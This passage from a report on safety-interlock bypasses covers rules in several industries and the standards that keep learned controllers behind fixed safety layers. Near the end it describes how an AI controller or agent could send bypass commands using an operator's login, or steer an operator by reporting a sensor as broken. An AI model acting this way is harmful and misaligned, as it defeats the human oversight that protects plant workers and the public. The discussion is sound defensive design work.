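Restoring the interlock can also cause trouble, because the furnace will trip if the repaired sensor still reads low when the operator removes the bypass. Elliott describes software that keeps the bypass in place in that situation. This prevents a needless shutdown if the reading is wrong, but the flow may really be low, so keeping the bypass in place should also trigger an urgent check of the flow.

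Engineers can also "force" a value through the computer they use to program the safety system. They might fix one level reading at 50% whatever the sensor measures, which leaves the other sensors able to trip the plant. They might also fix the output of a 2-out-of-3 vote so that the plant can never trip, whatever the sensors measure. Marszal reads the standard as allowing forcing only for maintenance, under a written procedure and with controlled access.

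### Reactors, aircraft and trains

Other industries also allow equipment to be out of service, but they specify more of the operators' response in advance. In the United States, a reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and what operators must do if it doesn't. If they can't complete the listed action in time, they have to shut the reactor down.

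For a faulty sensor channel, the action is often to set it permanently to "trip", which counts as one vote for a shutdown. The standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors typically allow 72 hours for this. Suppose one sensor in a 2-out-of-3 group fails. Setting it to "trip" turns the other two into a 1-out-of-2 pair, while bypassing it turns them into a 2-out-of-2 pair. With the earlier furnace sensor figures, the 2-out-of-2 pair would miss about 35 times as many emergencies, while the 1-out-of-2 pair would cause nearly 40 times as many spurious trips. The nuclear rule allows more spurious trips because a shutdown is usually safe.

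A minimum equipment list is an airline's list of what may be broken at take-off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and an airline's own list may be stricter but not looser. An entry may require mechanics to secure the broken part or pilots to avoid certain weather. Most entries have a repair deadline of 3, 10 or 120 days. The list's great advantage is that engineers write it when no flight is waiting to leave. NASA's managers, by contrast, relaxed their rule on the Shuttle's fuel sensors during a launch campaign.

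The US rule for older automatic train-stop and cab-signal equipment handles bypasses neatly by tying a train's speed limit to the protection that remains. If the device fails on the way, the train may continue at restricted speed, which means the driver must be able to stop within half the distance he can see and may not exceed 20 mph. The limit rises to 40 mph if automatic signals along the track are working, and to 79 mph once railway staff keep the whole section ahead clear of other trains.

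### Machines that need to run with the guard open

European law has an answer to the missing set-up modes that the German surveys found. If a machine has to run with a guard open, it needs a special operating mode, and selecting this mode must do four things at once:

- It disables every other mode.
- Dangerous parts move only while the operator holds down a control.
- They move only under conditions that reduce the risk, such as low speed.
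- Touching one of the machine's sensors cannot start a dangerous movement.

If a manufacturer can't meet all four conditions, the mode must activate other protection that makes the working area safe. The designer has built this bypass in, and releasing the control stops the movement.

ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for guards, requires the designer to consider how an operator could foreseeably defeat the switch with tape, wire, a coin or a spare part. The remedies depend on how strong the incentive to defeat the switch is, and include hiding it, fixing it with screws that are hard to undo, and pairing it with a coded actuator. A highly coded switch responds to only one of more than 1,000 possible codes, so a spare actuator from another machine is unlikely to work.

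KANBrief puts reducing the incentive to defeat an interlock first, making it harder to defeat second and detecting defeat third. Detection can be simple. If operators have to open a door to load each part, but its switch has shown "closed" for 200 parts in a row, somebody has probably defeated the switch. KANBrief noted in 2012 that few standards for particular kinds of machine explained how to prevent defeat, although the general design standard required manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse.

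### Who decides in an emergency

All these rules settle most decisions before a fault occurs and require a replacement for the lost protection. They differ more in who may decide what to do when the planned response doesn't suit the situation.

| Setting | Who may depart from the normal rule in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Process plant under IEC 61511 | The bypass clauses name nobody, so the plant's procedures have to |
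| US reactor | The operating company, with a licensed senior operator's approval |
| US aircraft | The pilot in command |
| US train with a failed train-stop device | The rule sets the speed and gives the driver no power to exceed it |
| Machine with a locked guard | Anyone trapped inside, using the escape release |

A US reactor operator may break a licence condition only when public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would obviously protect people equally well. The company must then tell the regulator within an hour. The South African analyst who overrode a shutdown system "to save the plant" would not have met this test. A pilot has more freedom and can depart from the general operating rules as far as an emergency requires. The pilot must send a written report only if the FAA asks for one.

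These differences make sense. A pilot may have seconds to act, and nobody on the ground can see everything the pilot can. A reactor has a qualified crew on shift, and a driver can usually make a train safe by stopping it. Someone trapped in a machine needs to get out at once, and opening the guard leaves the interlock working, so the machine still stops.

Process plants would benefit from a similarly explicit rule. Without one, whoever is at the panel during an emergency has to decide both whether to bypass an interlock and whether they are allowed to.

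### What the rules require of a learned controller

Almost no current standards or laws outright require a learned controller to operate behind a safety layer that contains no machine learning, but several make such a layer the easiest way to comply.

| Text | Status | Separate, non-learned layer |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Standard, second edition (2010) in force | Needed in effect if the controller itself can't meet the standard |
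| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, no requirements | One option |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | One option, with requirements for how to use it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification for road vehicles | Not required, but needs evidence and limits enforced in operation |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Fixed limits required, by any method |
| EU AI Act | Law, high-risk duties delayed | Not required, but needs human control and robustness |
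| Aviation guidance on AI | Mostly guidance and drafts | A recognised method |
| US nuclear rules | Law on separate protection, guidance on AI | Separate layer required, non-learned one expected |
| Joint guidance on industrial AI | Advice from governments | Preferred |

#### General safety standards

IEC 61508 predates modern machine learning, but one of its limits strongly affects learned controllers. Engineers may not claim that a controller has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they build it to the standard. If such a failure would cause an accident, and a company will accept only one accident in 1,000 years, it needs separate protection that misses no more than about one failure in 90. A developer can therefore use a neural network without proving much about it, as long as they can prove that the separate protection is reliable enough.

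The 2010 edition also marks using AI within safety functions to correct faults as "not recommended" at the three highest of its four safety levels. Developers may still use it, but they would have to justify the choice.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the third edition of IEC 61508. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) shows that voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 and that the text is still in development. The new edition sorts AI into three classes. Developers can assess Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient method for Class III.

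According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft of Part 1 applied to Class I, and to Class II only together with the extra requirements in TS 22440. For Class III, it applied the standard's safety levels to the hardware that runs the software but left the software itself out of scope. The draft of Part 3, on software, was less clear. Its scope, as BSI published it, named all three classes without specifying whether Classes II and III had to meet further conditions. The final text needs to settle this because it matters to anyone who wants to use a large neural network as a safety function.

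ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and the use of AI to design safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged. One clause covers a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits, much like the safety layers described earlier. Other clauses cover redundancy, statistical evaluation and more robust training, so supervision is one method among several.

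The report also warns that when a controller continues to learn in service, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. A fixed layer avoids part of this problem, because its own tests stay valid if they covered every command the controller could send.

TS 22440 will turn this guidance into requirements. The German standards body DIN's listing, *Artificial intelligence*, gives the same three uses of AI for Part 1, so a developer could still put the AI inside the safety function. Part 3, which contains the examples, was at an earlier stage, since ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026.

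#### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document backed by less agreement than a full international standard. Engineers therefore shouldn't treat it as settled, although the trade press often calls it a standard.

Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) describes two of the standard's requirements. Developers must define the conditions in which the AI can operate safely and show that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving. They must also provide evidence that the AI behaves safely in a representative range of real conditions. Enforcing the limits requires some kind of runtime monitor, which could itself be learned. Given Butler and Finelli's figures for testing, a developer with a simple monitor would have an easier case to make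 than one who relied on driving evidence alone.

#### The European Union's two laws

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a fixed layer. It prohibits control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy from making the machine act beyond its defined task or permitted movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

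The Regulation lets the manufacturer choose how to enforce these limits. For a robot arm, the obvious choice is a separate device that cuts the power if the arm leaves its permitted space. The manufacturer may instead use machine learning for the safety function, but if the system is self-evolving, an independent body must assess it, which makes bringing it to market slower and more expensive.

The term "self-evolving" plainly fits a robot that keeps learning after a factory buys it. It fits less well if the manufacturer trains a network, freezes it and then sells the robot, even though that controller is also learned.

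The AI Act relies more on people. A high-risk AI system must let the people overseeing it disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop with a button or something similar. These people must also be aware that people tend to trust automatic recommendations too much. The system must be robust against errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this, but the Act does not require them.

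A 2026 amendment delayed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own rules.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that using a stop button midway through a physical action can create new risks. For example, a robot that stops while pouring molten metal may be more dangerous than one that finishes pouring. He recommends that engineers approve a way to end each action, then test the robot by withdrawing its permission at random moments. This is good advice for any safety layer, since tests that always start from a convenient position will miss the worst moments.

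#### Aviation, nuclear power and industrial plants

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that aviation, space and nuclear authorities have converged on one pattern, in which an independent check limits the learned component and a person can override it. They work for a company whose product follows this pattern. They claim in their abstract that official guidance "now requires" it, which is too strong because, as they acknowledge later, their sources include a gap assessment, a proposed rule, regulators' concept papers and an unfinished standard, which are not a single certification system.

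In aviation, the European regulator's papers and the FAA's 2024 roadmap focus on evidence of how developers train and verify learned components. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, describes how a runtime monitor can keep a complex aircraft function within safe bounds. Developers can use this method to support a safety case, but they still need evidence about the whole aircraft. The FAA has also been cautious with its own systems. Grosvenor and colleagues report that it introduced AI into an airspace management system in September 2026 but left air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

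The nuclear rules are stricter, and they apply whether or not the controller is learned. US law requires a reactor's protection system to be separate enough from the control system that it still works after any single control component fails. A learned controller could therefore run the pumps and valves, but the protection system has to work without it. The law does not explicitly forbid machine learning in the protection system. However, Grosvenor and colleagues describe a 2024 assessment for the US nuclear regulator in which physics-based models are expected in roles that matter for safety.

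In December 2025, cyber-security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. They advised against letting large language models make safety decisions in these systems. They also recommended that people remain responsible and that plants have a safe way to continue or stop if the AI fails. The guidance is not binding, but it is clearer than most of the standards about where language models should not be used.

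### Who should hold the power to override

A safety layer that nobody can override will eventually act on readings from a broken sensor. But if the controller can override it, the layer offers no protection when the controller is wrong. The rules mostly resolve this by letting authorised people bypass the layer while giving the controller no means to do so.

The word "override" is used for two different powers. The AI Act lets people override the controller, for example by stopping it, while IEC 61511 lets them bypass the safety layer. Stopping a factory robot usually makes it safer, so anyone nearby should be able to do it. Bypassing the safety layer removes protection, so it should require a good reason, substitute protection and someone else's approval. Giving the same people both powers through the same screen would make bypassing too easy.

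IEC 61511 already supports keeping a learned controller out of the safety system. The safety system's operator screens must not allow changes to its program, and information from the ordinary control system must not compromise safety. But Elliott notes that some plants send bypass commands through the ordinary control system. A learned controller running there, or an AI agent with an operator's login, might be able to send the same commands, and a password would be little protection because software can use one.

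This is a good reason to keep a physical key, which software can't turn. Key switches do have drawbacks. Elliott lists several, including that anybody can turn one, that people bypass the wrong device and that there is no record of who did it. A sensible design would require a person to turn a key wired directly to the safety system, while separate software records the bypass and ends it on time.

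The controller could still influence the operator who holds the key. Suppose it reports that the low-flow sensor is broken and recommends a bypass. If the operator's only evidence is the controller's estimate of the flow, the controller is in effect making the decision. The operator needs a flow reading that did not pass through the controller.

People are also too slow to approve a bypass when a safety layer has half a second to brake a car. Fixed logic can handle some broken sensors instead, by voting or by rejecting impossible readings. The safety layer stays active, and the remaining sensors can still stop the car. The logic also needs a rule for when too few sensors are left, such as slowing down while the car still can.

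The hardest case is a machine with nobody on site that can't always stop safely. Grosvenor and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator, in its proposed 2026 rule for very small reactors, anticipates autonomous operation. A reactor can usually shut down and stay off until someone arrives, as long as it stays cool. But an aircraft without a pilot may lose its radio link as well as a sensor, and then nobody can override the fixed logic. Its designers have to decide before take-off which sensors that logic may ignore, and what the aircraft should do if the logic is wrong.
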